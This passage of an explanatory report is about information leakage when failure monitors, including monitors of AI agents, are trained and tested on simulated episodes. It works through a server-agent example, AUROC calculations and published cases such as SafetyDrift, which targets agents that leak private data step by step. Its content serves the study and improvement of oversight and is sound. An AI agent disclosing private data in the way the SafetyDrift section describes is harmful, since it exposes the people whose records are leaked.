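# Information leakage in monitors trained on simulated episodes

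## What a simulation-trained monitor is and what counts as leakage

A monitor is a classifier that uses evidence from a running system to estimate whether that system is failing or will fail. The system may be a robot, an industrial plant or an AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task through a series of actions. When the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person or an automatic safeguard intervenes. Engineers commonly build monitors with machine learning, by fitting a model to cases with known outcomes so that it can predict the outcome from the evidence. These cases often come from a simulator instead of the real system.

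Information leakage occurs when a fault in how developers assemble or test a monitor lets it learn from information it will not have in use. The test score is then usually too high, and the monitor does worse on the live system than on its developers' own data. Simulation makes this mistake easy because the program that produces the right answers also holds a lot of other information about them.

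### Why the labels come from simulation

A monitor needs to train on many runs that ended in failure to learn the early signs, and real systems produce few of them. If one run in a thousand fails, collecting 200 failures takes about 200,000 runs, and each failure may break a machine or wipe a database.

The other difficulty, which more money would not solve, is that a real system runs forward only once. If an agent fails a task, we can't tell from that run alone whether failure was already likely at the halfway point or whether something unlucky happened afterwards. A simulator can save its complete state at the halfway point and continue from there repeatedly. Each continuation is called a rollout. If seven out of eight rollouts fail, failure was probably already likely at the halfway point.

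*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a monitor that estimates whether a humanoid robot could make an emergency stop without falling or colliding. Failed trials on hardware are costly and can be catastrophic, and engineers cannot put a physical robot directly into an arbitrary mid-task state. The team therefore replayed states in a simulator and labeled each one by the outcome of a simulated stop.

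### A running example

Suppose a software agent does maintenance jobs on a company's servers. Its developers write 100 scenarios, each specifying a task, a setting and the starting conditions. In one scenario, the agent must move a customer database to a new server, and the developers have planted a fault that makes the access token it needs expire at step 14. They run each scenario from start to finish 20 times, which produces 2,000 episodes. Episodes of the same scenario differ because the agent's choices and the servers' response times vary at random.

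The monitor gives its estimate at step 10, from the part of the episode up to then (the prefix). At step 10 of every episode the simulator saves its state and runs eight rollouts, 16,000 in all. The label is "failure" if at least four of the eight fail and "safe" otherwise. With only eight rollouts, the labels depend partly on chance. An episode whose true risk of failure from step 10 is 20% gets the label "failure" about 6% of the time.

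The simulator holds far more at step 10 than a deployed monitor would have:

| Information | In the simulator | Available to the deployed monitor at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The task instruction | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's first ten actions and the servers' replies | Yes | Yes |
| Error messages and waiting times so far | Yes | Yes |
| The complete state of every server | Yes | Only what the logs record |
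| The planted fault and its cause | Yes | Only symptoms that have already appeared |
| The scenario's number and the random seed | Yes | No; a live job has neither |
| The outcomes of the eight rollouts | Yes, once they have run | No |
| The way the episode itself ends | Yes, once it has run | No |

The observable evidence is the data the deployed monitor will have. The planted fault and the unlogged parts of the servers' state are hidden state. A simulation-derived feature is an input that the developers compute from hidden state, rollouts or other simulator output, such as the share of rollouts that failed. An ordinary data file doesn't show which inputs are simulation-derived. A count of error messages and a count of failed rollouts are both columns of small whole numbers, and a developer can add either with one line of code.

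### Examples, test sets and cross-validation

In machine learning, an example is one case to learn from, which here is one episode as it stands at step 10. Its features are the inputs, such as the number of error messages so far or the longest wait for a reply. Its label is the answer the model should learn to predict. Developers fit the monitor on a training set and score it on a test set of other examples, because a model can simply memorise the examples it was trained on. The data scientist Claudia Perlich says in *Predictive Models on Random Data*, a Data Skeptic podcast interview, that a model that has memorised its data fails as soon as it is given something new.

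Developers often set aside a further set of examples, called a validation set, to choose between versions of the model or decide when to stop training. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development. Once a score has influenced a design decision, the examples used to compute it count as development data, regardless of what the file is called.

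A single split keeps some data out of training, and the resulting score depends on which examples happen to be held out, so developers often use cross-validation. With the 2,000 examples above, they might divide the data into five parts (folds) of 400, train on 1,600 examples, score the remaining 400, and repeat with a different fold held out until every example has a score from a model that did not train on it. Ten folds are also common.

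Cross-validation is less reliable when failures are rare. Perlich describes a data set of 100 examples with three positives. If a test fold contains one of the three, its share of positives is unusually high, which leaves the training set with an unusually low share. The model then predicts low probabilities for the fold where positives are most common. If the developers pool the predictions from all folds and rank them together, the model can appear to perform worse than guessing. Stratified folds, which each have about the same share of positives, reduce this effect, and it stops mattering with thousands of examples.

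Ordinary cross-validation also assumes that examples are independent. Twenty episodes of the same scenario are not independent, so grouped cross-validation keeps all of them on the same side of each split.

### AUROC on five examples

The score for most of what follows is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name it has a simple meaning: the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For a monitor the positives are the failures. Suppose it scores five episodes like this:

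| Episode | Label | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Failure | 0.9 |
| B | Safe | 0.6 |
| C | Failure | 0.4 |
| D | Safe | 0.3 |
| E | Safe | 0.1 |

Two failures and three safe episodes make six pairs. A outscores B, D and E, which gives three correct pairs. C outscores D and E but not B, which gives two more, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a monitor that scores every failure above every safe episode gets 1.

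AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 5/6. It also doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold, which Sharma (2026) gives as a reason for using it in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, a benchmark of common leakage mistakes. However, an operator cannot tell from AUROC how many false alarms to expect. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) therefore reports the false-alarm rate as well. Its monitors reached an AUROC of 1.00 on one suite of simulated tasks. On a real robot, the AUROC was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and the false-alarm rate was 13%. Such a drop in AUROC is not by itself evidence of leakage, since a real robot differs from a simulated one in many ways.

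### The definition of leakage

*Leakage in Data Mining*, by Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, gives the standard definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target is what the model predicts, so for a monitor it is the label. The journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), ties the definition to an explicit statement of what the model is for.

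Every useful feature carries information about the label. A monitor can use a feature legitimately if it will have that feature when it has to give its estimate, which depends on the monitor's job. In the running example, the share of failed rollouts is a leaked feature because no one runs rollouts beside the live agent. But if the operators of a chemical plant keep a simulator in step with the real process and have time for eight rollouts before they must act, the share of failed rollouts is a fair input for their monitor, provided the label comes from somewhere else, such as a separate batch of rollouts. Similarly, the token's expiry time is hidden from a monitor that reads only the agent's log, but is a fair input for one with access to the credential service. A monitor that audits finished episodes may read the whole log, including everything after step 10.

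Baygin and colleagues also define leakage by prediction time, target population and intended use, and hold that no universal list of forbidden variables can replace these criteria. For example, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study that predicted hypertension using features that included the patient's use of anti-hypertensive drugs. That information does not yet exist for a new patient without a diagnosis, and it makes the prediction trivial for a patient already on the drugs.

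What counts as leakage is not always clear. Perlich recalls a competition to detect breast cancer from medical images, in which adding the patient's supposedly random identification number improved the model by about 30%. The organisers had pooled patients from four locations, including a screening centre with few cancer cases and a treatment centre with many, and each location had its own range of numbers. Removing the number did not fix the problem, because each site's scanner produced its own grey levels and the model could infer the location from the images. Perlich says that someone who planned to use the model at those same four sites might do better to include the location explicitly, but there would be no guarantee that the model would work at a fifth.

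A test set drawn from the same data can't reveal leakage, because it has the same flaw as the training set. A leaky monitor therefore passes the held-out test and fails later. In ordinary overfitting, a model fits the quirks of its training examples and does visibly worse on held-out ones.

### Leakage through features and through examples

Kaufman and colleagues discuss two pathways, which Sharma calls feature-level and example-level. In feature leakage, an input carries information about its own example's label that would be unavailable in use. The share of failed rollouts is the most direct case, since the developers computed the label from it. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) covers this case under "feature-to-target leakage", along with features that exist during learning but are missing at deployment. The paper concedes that the missing-feature case could be described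 as learning the wrong thing rather than as leakage, but counts it because it also inflates the estimate of how well the model generalises.

Example leakage occurs when related examples appear in both the training and test sets, so that the model can recognise test cases instead of predicting their outcomes. It can happen even when no feature is suspicious. If 16 episodes of the database scenario are in the training set and four are in the test set, a monitor can learn what that scenario looks like, and that it usually fails, without learning anything about failure. Kapoor and Narayanan treat dependence between training and test examples as leakage unless the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. Developers could therefore fairly train and test a monitor on all 100 jobs if it will only ever watch those jobs, but most want one that works on new jobs.

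Kapoor and Narayanan's own taxonomy is finer, with eight types under three headings:

- *No clean separation of training and test data.* This covers having no test set at all, preprocessing the two sets together, selecting features on both, and duplicates that fall on both sides.
- *Illegitimate features.* This heading has no subdivisions, because judging a feature takes knowledge of the particular problem.
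- *A test set that does not represent the cases of interest.* This covers test data from before the training period, dependence between training and test examples, and biased sampling.

Feature leakage is their second heading, and example leakage appears under the other two, as duplicates in one and dependence in the other. They also count biased sampling as leakage, which stretches the older usage, as they acknowledge. Read strictly, their definition would make any monitor tested only in simulation leaky if its simulated episodes did not represent live ones. Keeping leakage separate from unrepresentative simulation is more useful, since a developer can remove every leaked feature and still have an unrealistic simulator.

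In privacy and security research, "leakage" has an unrelated meaning, the disclosure of private data. *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (2021) uses "data leakage" for trained models that reveal details of their training data. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the robot monitor of the same name, describes a detector for secrets, such as credentials, that language-model agents reveal in their output. In this report, a monitor is leaky when information about the answer has got into its inputs or training set, even if no secret reaches an outsider.

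### How common leakage has been

Kapoor and Narayanan's survey is still the usual historical measure of leakage. They gathered 22 reviews, from 17 scientific fields, in which researchers had documented errors in machine-learning studies. All 22 included cases of leakage, and the errors affected 294 papers in total. In their own case study on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than older statistical ones, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

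They present 294 as a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistakes, which makes a systematic search hard, and because most of the reviewers had read the papers but not the code. The number is a count, not a rate, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a given study is to be leaky. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

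That list does not include the monitoring of simulated systems. The nearest fields are probably computer security, where one review found pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers, and IT operations, where another found them in three of nine. Dependence between training and test examples appears in 11 of the list's 41 entries, and illegitimate features appear in only seven. Leaked features may be rarer, or they may be harder to spot, since a reviewer can often recognise a bad split from a paper's methods section but has to know the problem well to see that a feature would not have existed yet when the prediction was made.

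## How shared simulations make a monitor look more accurate

A feature can leak the label without copying it. In the running example, where the monitor judges a server-maintenance agent at step 10, a feature can restate the rule that sets the label, copy hidden state, record something that happens after step 10, or come from the same rollouts as the label. These leaks inflate the test score by different amounts, and fixing one can leave another in place.

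### Restating the labelling rule

If the monitor's features include the share of rollouts that failed, it only has to learn the label's cut-off, which is four out of eight. The column containing that share may have a harmless-sounding name, such as "estimated risk".

*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* illustrates this kind of feature-to-target leakage with clustering. Researchers cluster their data using some features, then train a classifier on the same features to predict the cluster number. The classifier only has to reverse-engineer the clustering, so its cross-validated accuracy is likely to be too optimistic. The paper adds that training such a classifier to assign new cases to the clusters is still valid.

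The same exception applies to monitors. Suppose the developers had labelled an episode "failure" whenever its first ten steps contained three or more error messages. A monitor that counts error messages would then get an AUROC of 1 both in testing and in use, because live logs contain error messages too. The score would be correct for that label, but it wouldn't show that the monitor can predict whether jobs fail.

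### Copying hidden state

In the database scenario, a column containing the planted fault's type or the access token's remaining lifetime reveals the cause of the failure to the monitor four steps before the first symptom. Some leaks are harder to notice. If the simulator writes a debugging field only in episodes with a planted fault, the monitor can detect the fault from the field's presence alone.

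The monitor learns something true from a column that records planted faults, since a token that expires halfway through a job does make the job fail. But the column also needs a value for live jobs. If the software fills it in with a zero, and zero meant "no planted fault" in training, the monitor will treat every live job as free of faults.

*On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* also counts a similar case in radiology as feature-to-target leakage. While labeling each image as healthy or diseased, experts note the size and location of any abnormality. A model trained on the images and the notes does well in cross-validation. But the model is meant to spare the experts that work, so there will be no notes when a hospital uses it.

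### Recording what happens after the prefix

*Dream2Discern* (2026), a paper on predicting failures in teams of language-model agents, lists what a runtime auditor lacks when it makes a prediction: the later interactions, the outcome, and the final length of the episode. The length is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a database job stops at step 15 because its token expires, while a successful one takes 30 steps. A developer adds a "progress" feature, the current step divided by the total number of steps. At step 10, it is 0.67 for the failed job and 0.33 for the successful one. No one can calculate this feature until the episode is over, even though it appears to describe the present.

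An experiment with coding agents suggests how much an episode's length can reveal about its outcome. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent from saved points in 47 failed runs to measure how its chance of success changed from step to step. Each continuation could use only the steps left in the original run's budget of 100. Of the 15,576 continuations, 31% used up the budget, and all of those failed. A monitor given the final step count could have identified them as failures without any evidence about the agent's work.

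Leaking other information from the future inflates a model's score much less than leaking the label. In the paper on *bioLeak*, a software package for preventing and detecting leakage in biomedical models, Korkmaz (2026) added various leaked features to artificial data. In the settings with a real signal, the average AUROC without leakage was 0.75. Adding a later value of a measured quantity raised it by 0.028, while adding a noisy copy of the label raised it by 0.244. Korkmaz warns against treating these figures as a general ranking, since they depend on how the simulation generated the data.

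### Eight rollouts with nothing to predict

A feature that shares rollouts with the label can make a monitor look useful even when there is nothing to predict. Suppose that every episode has the same 30% chance of failure from step 10 onwards. The first ten steps then don't help predict which episodes will fail, so any monitor that doesn't share rollouts with the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

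The developers run eight rollouts from each saved state, using fresh random numbers for each rollout. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the label be the outcome of the first rollout alone. The feature is the number of failures among all eight. This count includes the labelled rollout, so it partly reveals the label, even though it looks like a reasonable estimate of risk.

We now pick one example labelled "failure" and one labelled "safe". In the failure example, the labelled rollout adds 1 to the count, so the count is 1 + A, where A is the number of failures among the other seven rollouts. In the safe example, the labelled rollout adds nothing, so the count is B, the number of failures among that example's other seven rollouts. A and B are independent, and each follows the Binomial(7, 0.3) distribution, which describes the number of failures in seven independent tries with a 30% chance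 of failure each.

AUROC is the chance that 1 + A is greater than B, plus half the chance that they are equal. If D = B − A, this becomes:

AUROC = P(D ≤ 0) + ½ P(D = 1)

The probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 failures in seven tries are 0.082, 0.247, 0.318, 0.227, 0.097, 0.025 and 0.004, and seven failures almost never happen. Squaring these probabilities and adding them gives P(D = 0) = 0.230. Since A and B have the same distribution, D is as likely to be positive as negative, so P(D ≤ 0) = (1 + 0.230)/2 = 0.615. Multiplying each probability by the next and adding the products gives P(D = 1) = 0.195. The AUROC is P(D ≤ 0) plus half of P(D = 1), which is 0.615 + 0.098, or about 0.71.

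With only two rollouts, the labelled one makes up half of the count. D equals 1 only if the other rollout fails in the safe example and succeeds in the failure example, which has a chance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The AUROC is then 0.79 + 0.105 = 0.895. More rollouts dilute the leak, but slowly:

| Feature | Label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among 2 rollouts | Outcome of one of the 2 | 0.895 |
| Failures among 4 rollouts | Outcome of one of the 4 | 0.79 |
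| Failures among 8 rollouts | Outcome of one of the 8 | 0.71 |
| Failures among 100 rollouts | Outcome of one of the 100 | 0.56 |
| Failures among 8 rollouts | "At least 4 of the 8 failed" | 1 |
| Failures among 8 fresh rollouts | Either kind of label, from other rollouts | 0.5 |

The label in the running example, "at least four of the eight failed", gives a perfect AUROC because every failure example has a count of four or more and every safe example has a count of three or less. About 19% of the examples would get the label "failure", and they would differ from the rest only by luck. If the developers run a separate batch of rollouts for the feature, the count and the label are independent and the AUROC drops to 0.5.

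### When some episodes are riskier than others

Real jobs differ in risk, so a count of failed rollouts usually reflects both risk and luck. Suppose that, from step 10, half the episodes have a 10% chance of failing and the other half have a 50% chance, and the label is again the outcome of one rollout. A monitor that had the exact risk of every episode would reach an AUROC of 0.74. No monitor could do better using only knowledge of the agent and the servers, because the rest of the outcome depends on random events that have not happened yet. A count from eight fresh rollouts gets 0.72, but if the eight include the labelled rollout, the count gets 0.83, which exceeds the limit because the count includes the outcome being predicted.

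A monitor's measured accuracy differs less between shared and fresh rollouts when most outcomes are nearly certain. Shen and colleagues first ran their agent eight times on each of 150 programming tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 of them and failed every time on 28. On tasks like these, a feature and a label computed from the same runs share little random error. When the outcome is less certain, eight runs can give a rough estimate of the chance of success. When they repeated their batches of eight continuations at 30 saved points, the median difference between the two estimates was zero, but the largest was 0.38.

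Shen and colleagues may also have encountered a mild version of the same problem when they tested restarts. They picked the points where restarting looked better than continuing, and estimated from their existing runs that 45% of restarts from those points would succeed. In 240 new runs, the agent succeeded 39% of the time. They attribute the shortfall to picking points where the estimates happened to favour a restart. This is plausible, but the interval for the difference runs from 15 percentage points lower to 4 higher, so there may have been no such effect.

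### Why holding out whole scenarios does not help

Suppose the developers train the monitor on 80 scenarios and test it on the other 20. In training, the monitor learns that a higher count of failed rollouts makes the label "failure" more likely. In the test scenarios, the count again includes the labelled rollout, so the same pattern holds and the expected AUROC is still 0.71.

A developer could get the same figure without training the monitor, by ranking the test examples by their counts. The derivation above doesn't involve a training set or a scenario because the leak is between two columns of the same row, and moving rows between the training and test sets doesn't change their contents. For the same reason, the other figures in the table don't change.

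Korkmaz demonstrates this by fitting models to artificial data from 40 subjects, with three measurements each and predictors that are pure noise. All measurements of a subject stay in the same fold. The model's AUROC is 0.54, close to guessing. Adding each subject's average outcome as a feature raises it to 0.92 with the same folds. Some of that gain reflects a real pattern, since each simulated subject has its own tendency towards one outcome. Korkmaz also ran a larger set of simulations with grouped folds and no genuine signal. Features that averaged the outcomes within a group still produced an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73, and a noisy copy of the label produced 0.99.

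Example leakage, by contrast, depends on how the developers split the data, since a monitor trained on some episodes of a scenario can use their usual outcome to predict the rest. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* reports that, in a group of people that included siblings, predictions of psychological test scores from brain scans were more accurate overall when siblings could fall on both sides of the split than when families stayed together. Because grouping related examples does not remove a leaked column, and deleting the column does not group the examples, Baygin and colleagues prescribe a different remedy for each problem. For related examples, they recommend splitting the data by independent groups. For leaked labels, they recommend specifying when the prediction is made, tracing where each variable comes from and removing any that would not exist yet. Korkmaz measured both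 effects in data on ovarian cancer survival from 14 studies. Letting samples from the same study fall on both sides raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.72, and adding three deliberately leaked features raised it further to 0.81.

### Leakage and real extra evidence

Conditional mutual information gives a general way to describe what a feature adds. Let Y be the label, X the observable evidence and Z the simulation-derived feature. The conditional mutual information, written I(Y; Z | X), is the average amount by which Z reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has X:

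I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero.

Developers often train classifiers by minimising cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the true answer. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that, for an ideal predictor, adding a feature lowers the expected loss by exactly the conditional mutual information. If this value is positive for Z, a model can therefore reduce its loss by using Z, wherever Z came from.

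Suppose X carries no information about the label, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If k of the eight rollouts failed, the labelled rollout has a k/8 chance of being one of them. Knowing k leaves 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the label, averaged over all values of k. The count therefore provides 0.10 bits of information about a label that no one could have predicted, whereas a count from fresh rollouts provides none.

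If Z is calculated from X alone, like the number of error messages in the first ten steps, the value is zero. A positive value means Z contains information from outside the observable evidence, but that isn't always leakage. For example, if the company installs disk-temperature sensors on its live servers, their readings may have a positive value, and the developers should add them to X.

A positive value is leakage if the monitor will not have Z when it must judge, or if Z is related to the training label in a way that it won't be related to real outcomes. The second problem can occur even when Z is available, as at the chemical plant from the previous section, whose operators have time to run eight rollouts before they act. Their monitor will have the count when deployed, but the plant's actual future is not one of those eight rollouts. If the training label came from one of them, then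 with the mixture of 10% and 50% risks above, an AUROC of 0.83 in testing would fall to 0.72 at the plant, even with a perfect simulator.

Developers can distinguish information about the system from information about random events after step 10 by also conditioning on S, the complete state saved at step 10, excluding the random numbers that the simulator will draw later. I(Y; Z | X, S) is zero when Z is a count from fresh rollouts or a copy of hidden state, because neither adds information about Y once S is known. A positive value means that Z contains information about the later random events, which happens with shared rollouts and with features recorded after the prefix. This check does not detect a copied planted fault, even though the live monitor will not have that information.

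A value of zero for I(Y; Z | X) doesn't show that a feature is harmless either, because the result about training loss assumes an ideal predictor. If an expert could infer the planted fault from ten steps of logs, the fault column adds no information in principle. But a model trained on 2,000 examples may not learn that inference and may rely on the column instead, in which case it will do worse when the column is missing.

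The monitor's predictions usually can't show whether information leaked. In the eight-rollout case, the best prediction from the count is k/8, and these predictions are well calibrated. Half of the examples that get 50%, for instance, turn out to be failures. Jacobs (2026), in *A prior-free blind detection of information leakage from model predictions*, proves more generally that no calculation on the predictions can distinguish a leaky model from one without leakage if the two have the same calibration and rank cases equally well. An auditor then needs an outside estimate of the best achievable score, like the 0.74 above, which was easy to calculate only because the risks were invented.

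Near-copies of the label are an exception. They produce a group of top-ranked cases that all turn out positive, and Jacobs proves that a legitimate predictor of an uncertain outcome can't do that. For subtler leaks, developers have to trace how and when each feature gets its value.

### SafetyDrift

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents whose steps each look harmless but together disclose private data. For example, an agent might read customer records, save some to a file and then email the file to someone outside the company. The monitor's design is close enough to the running example that we can check it for both kinds of leakage.

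The 357 episodes came from 40 scenarios in four categories, each run 5 to 10 times in a simulated environment. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five risk levels. The highest, "violated", applies when an agent that has accessed sensitive data and used the network takes an action that can't be undone.

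Dhodapkar and Pishori used the training episodes to estimate how often agents move from one risk level to another in each category. The monitor uses these rates to look up the chance of a violation within a set number of steps, and raises an alarm if that chance exceeds a threshold. On 72 test episodes, it detected 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe episodes.

The labels and the monitor's inputs come from the same procedure. For 85% of steps, fixed rules assign the agent's state based on the tool it used and how sensitive the files were. A language model judges the other 15%. The monitor applies this procedure only to steps the agent has already taken or proposed, and tries to predict a later violation. So if a live system also has a record of which files are sensitive, sharing the procedure isn't feature leakage in the strict sense.

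The inputs and labels share the same mistakes. The rules take into account that an agent sent an email after opening a sensitive file, but not what the email contained. If the agent had removed all private details, the episode could still count as a violation, and the monitor's prediction of a violation would be scored as correct. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. The 94.7% detection rate therefore applies to violations as the rules define them, and people who read the emails might arrive at a different figure.

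The second check is whether the split kept episodes of the same scenario together. The paper reports 285 episodes in the training set and 72 in the test set, with similar proportions of categories and violations, but does not mention grouping them by scenario. If the split ignored scenarios, one with nine episodes would have about an 87% chance of appearing in both sets. It is unclear how much that would matter. The monitor consists of small tables of transition rates for each category and has no input that identifies the scenario, so it has little capacity to memorise one.

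The task category itself may matter more. All 100 communication episodes ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling episodes, compared with 4 of 90 for system administration and 2 of 67 for debugging. A test set with the same proportions would have about 40 episodes from the two riskier categories, 36 with a violation and four without. A rule that flagged every communication or data-handling episode, and nothing else, would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and give false alarms on four of the 34 safe episodes (11.8%), which exactly matches the published result.

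This match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the monitor relies on the category alone. Another result also suggests this. When Dhodapkar and Pishori built a version that also took the agent's previous state into account, both figures stayed exactly the same.

The category is a legitimate input if operators can identify it from the task description. Only a test on scenarios absent from training could show whether new communication tasks would lead to violations as often as these ten did. The published results include no such test, so they don't establish whether the score is inflated. A small additional experiment with a different language model (19 episodes) doesn't help because it used 20 of the same 40 scenarios.

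## Removing features the monitor will not have at run time

Tracing where features come from takes patience more than statistics. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the moment at which the monitor must judge.
2. List every feature with its source, the time at which its value becomes known, and the code that computes it.
3. Sort each feature as observed, computable from observed evidence, simulator-only, label-derived or bookkeeping.
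4. Drop every feature that is simulator-only, label-derived or bookkeeping.
5. Refit the monitor on the features that remain.

The developers need to specify the moment of judgment more precisely than "step 10". In the running example, the monitor judges after the servers have replied to the agent's tenth action and before the agent takes its eleventh. If the company's log collector forwards new entries only every 30 seconds, the latest replies may not have reached the monitor by then. The developers must either leave those replies out of the training data or delay the judgment until they arrive. The judgment must also come early enough to leave time to intervene, since an alarm at step 13 does little good if the access token expires at step 14.

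### Sorting the features of the running example

An observed feature is something the live system records directly, such as the task instruction. A computable feature is calculated from such records. A simulator-only feature is one that only the simulator could supply at step 10, either because it is hidden state or because the simulator has already run the rest of the episode. Label-derived features come from the labels or from the rollouts used to produce them. Bookkeeping features are those the developers use to keep track of their runs, such as random seeds, scenario names and file paths. Monitors that read language-model agents' transcripts also need a rule about which parts they may see.

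| Feature | What the code reads | When the value is known | Category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | Job request | Before step 1 | Observed | Keep |
| Number of error messages | Log, steps 1–10 | Step 10 | Computable | Keep |
| Longest wait for a reply | Log, steps 1–10 | Step 10 | Computable | Keep |
| Average wait for a reply | Log of the whole episode | End of the episode | Simulator-only | Drop, or rewrite |
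| Progress (current step ÷ total steps) | Length of the episode | End of the episode | Simulator-only | Drop |
| Token's remaining lifetime | Simulated credential service | Before step 1 | Simulator-only | Drop |
| Type of planted fault | Scenario file | Before step 1 | Simulator-only | Drop |
| "Estimated risk" | Outcomes of the eight rollouts | After the rollouts | Label-derived | Drop |
| Scenario's failure rate | Labels of its other episodes | After labelling | Label-derived | Drop |
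| Errors relative to the scenario's average | Log and scenario number | After all episodes | Bookkeeping | Drop |
| Path of the log file | File system | Before step 1 | Bookkeeping | Drop |

Three features remain. The average wait is removed because its code averages over the finished episode, so the value includes waits from step 11 onwards. A developer who looked only at the column's name and source would have kept it, since it is a sensible feature and live jobs produce the same kind of log. It can be added back once someone rewrites the code.

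The planted fault is already in the simulator before step 1, so a check that rejects only values from after step 10 would let it through. The list therefore needs both a source and a time for each feature.

A feature computed from several inputs belongs in the worst of their categories. For example, the number of errors relative to the scenario's average uses a legitimate count, but a live job has no scenario and therefore no such average. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, warns that having many features makes an illegitimate one more likely and makes each harder to scrutinise. Applying the rule automatically saves work here. If a program has generated 500 features from 20 raw inputs, the developers can categorise the 20 by hand and have a script use those categories to classify the 500.

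Even an arbitrary bookkeeping value, such as a seed, can reveal whether a scenario has a planted fault. If the developers ran all the scenarios with planted faults first, a low seed indicates a fault, much as patient numbers indicated the hospital in the breast cancer competition that Perlich recalls. A folder called "token_expiry" reveals even more, because it names the fault.

Developers need to refit the model without the leaked column, because a model that learned to use the column will still depend on it after someone blanks it out. They should also redo every choice they made while the column was present, including the alarm threshold. An automatic selection step may already have dropped a feature such as the error count, because a near-copy of the label makes all other features look useless by comparison.

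### Cutting the log before computing anything

Under the prefix-only rule, nothing recorded after the moment of judgement may affect the monitor's inputs. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, state the rule formally for a different kind of early warning, which predicts from online course records whether a student will pass. Let R be all the time-stamped records of one example and R(≤t) the records with time stamps up to t. The features x(t) must then be a fixed function φ of the early records alone:

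x(t) = φ(R(≤t))

Filtering out later records can fail if it happens after other operations. If a program computes an average over the whole course and then deletes the rows after day t, the average still reflects the deleted rows. Joining tables can also leak later information if one of them still contains later submissions. LEAP, the protocol that Lê and colleagues propose, therefore cuts every source at t before any join or calculation. For each example and group of features, the program also logs the latest time stamp among the records it read, and halts the run if that is later than t.

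They tested this on 32,593 student enrolments from the Open University in Britain. On day 7, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.715 with LEAP applied. When they deliberately let in later records, it reached 0.967, and later assessment records alone were enough to reach 0.962. Seven more weeks of legitimate evidence raised the best AUROC only to 0.860.

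The university's data give the date a student submitted an assignment but not the date the grade appeared. LEAP excludes fields with no recorded time of availability unless the researchers state an assumption about them, and Lê and colleagues assumed that a grade was visible as soon as the student submitted the work. This assumption probably matters little on day 7, when the number of clicks was the most important feature in one of their better models. By day 56 the most important feature was the average grade, so the 0.860 depends much more on the assumption.

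### A case where the rule changed little at first

Atkinson (2026), who works for the company Verificate, used the same student data in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* and found that removing the leak left some scores almost as high as before. The models were trained to recommend one of five actions for a student, such as a call from a tutor, a reminder or no action. The "correct" action came from a fixed rule that takes the student's final result into account. Atkinson measured fidelity, the share of cases in which the model picked the same action as the rule.

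In a run that included the final result, XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, reached a fidelity of 99.4% to 99.9%. Under the prefix-only rule, it did as follows on 800 students:

| Day of the course | XGBoost, prefix only | Always choosing the most common action |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| 28 | 98.5% | 61.9% |
| 56 | 93.6% | 70.1% |
| 112 | 89.9% | 70.9% |

The rule did not noticeably reduce performance on day 14, but reduced it by about ten percentage points by day 112. The comparison may not be clean, because Atkinson places the leak in the "first decision rule", and the published labelling rule still includes the final result in that step.

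The model's fidelity is 99.8% two weeks into a course, but its task is mostly to reproduce the labelling rule, not to predict who will pass. Besides the final result, the rule uses the student's score, lateness, clicks, earlier attempts and credits, and the model has all five as inputs. Atkinson attributes the high fidelity to this close match between features and rule. The final result enters only one clause, which recommends no action for students who pass with a score of at least 60 and are at most three days late. Later clauses would usually give "no action" to a student who fails with the same score and lateness. The exceptions are students with a score below 65 and fewer than 200 clicks, and students with several earlier attempts and a heavy load of credits.

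*Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) uses the term "defining features" for the measurements in a consensus definition that doctors use to diagnose an illness. Using these features is legitimate, unlike using leaked ones, because the doctor has them at the time of diagnosis. They pass the sorting procedure, as does an error count when the label is based on error messages. A developer should still mark such features on the list so that no one takes a high score as evidence that the monitor can predict the outcome in advance.

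### Why labels may use hidden state

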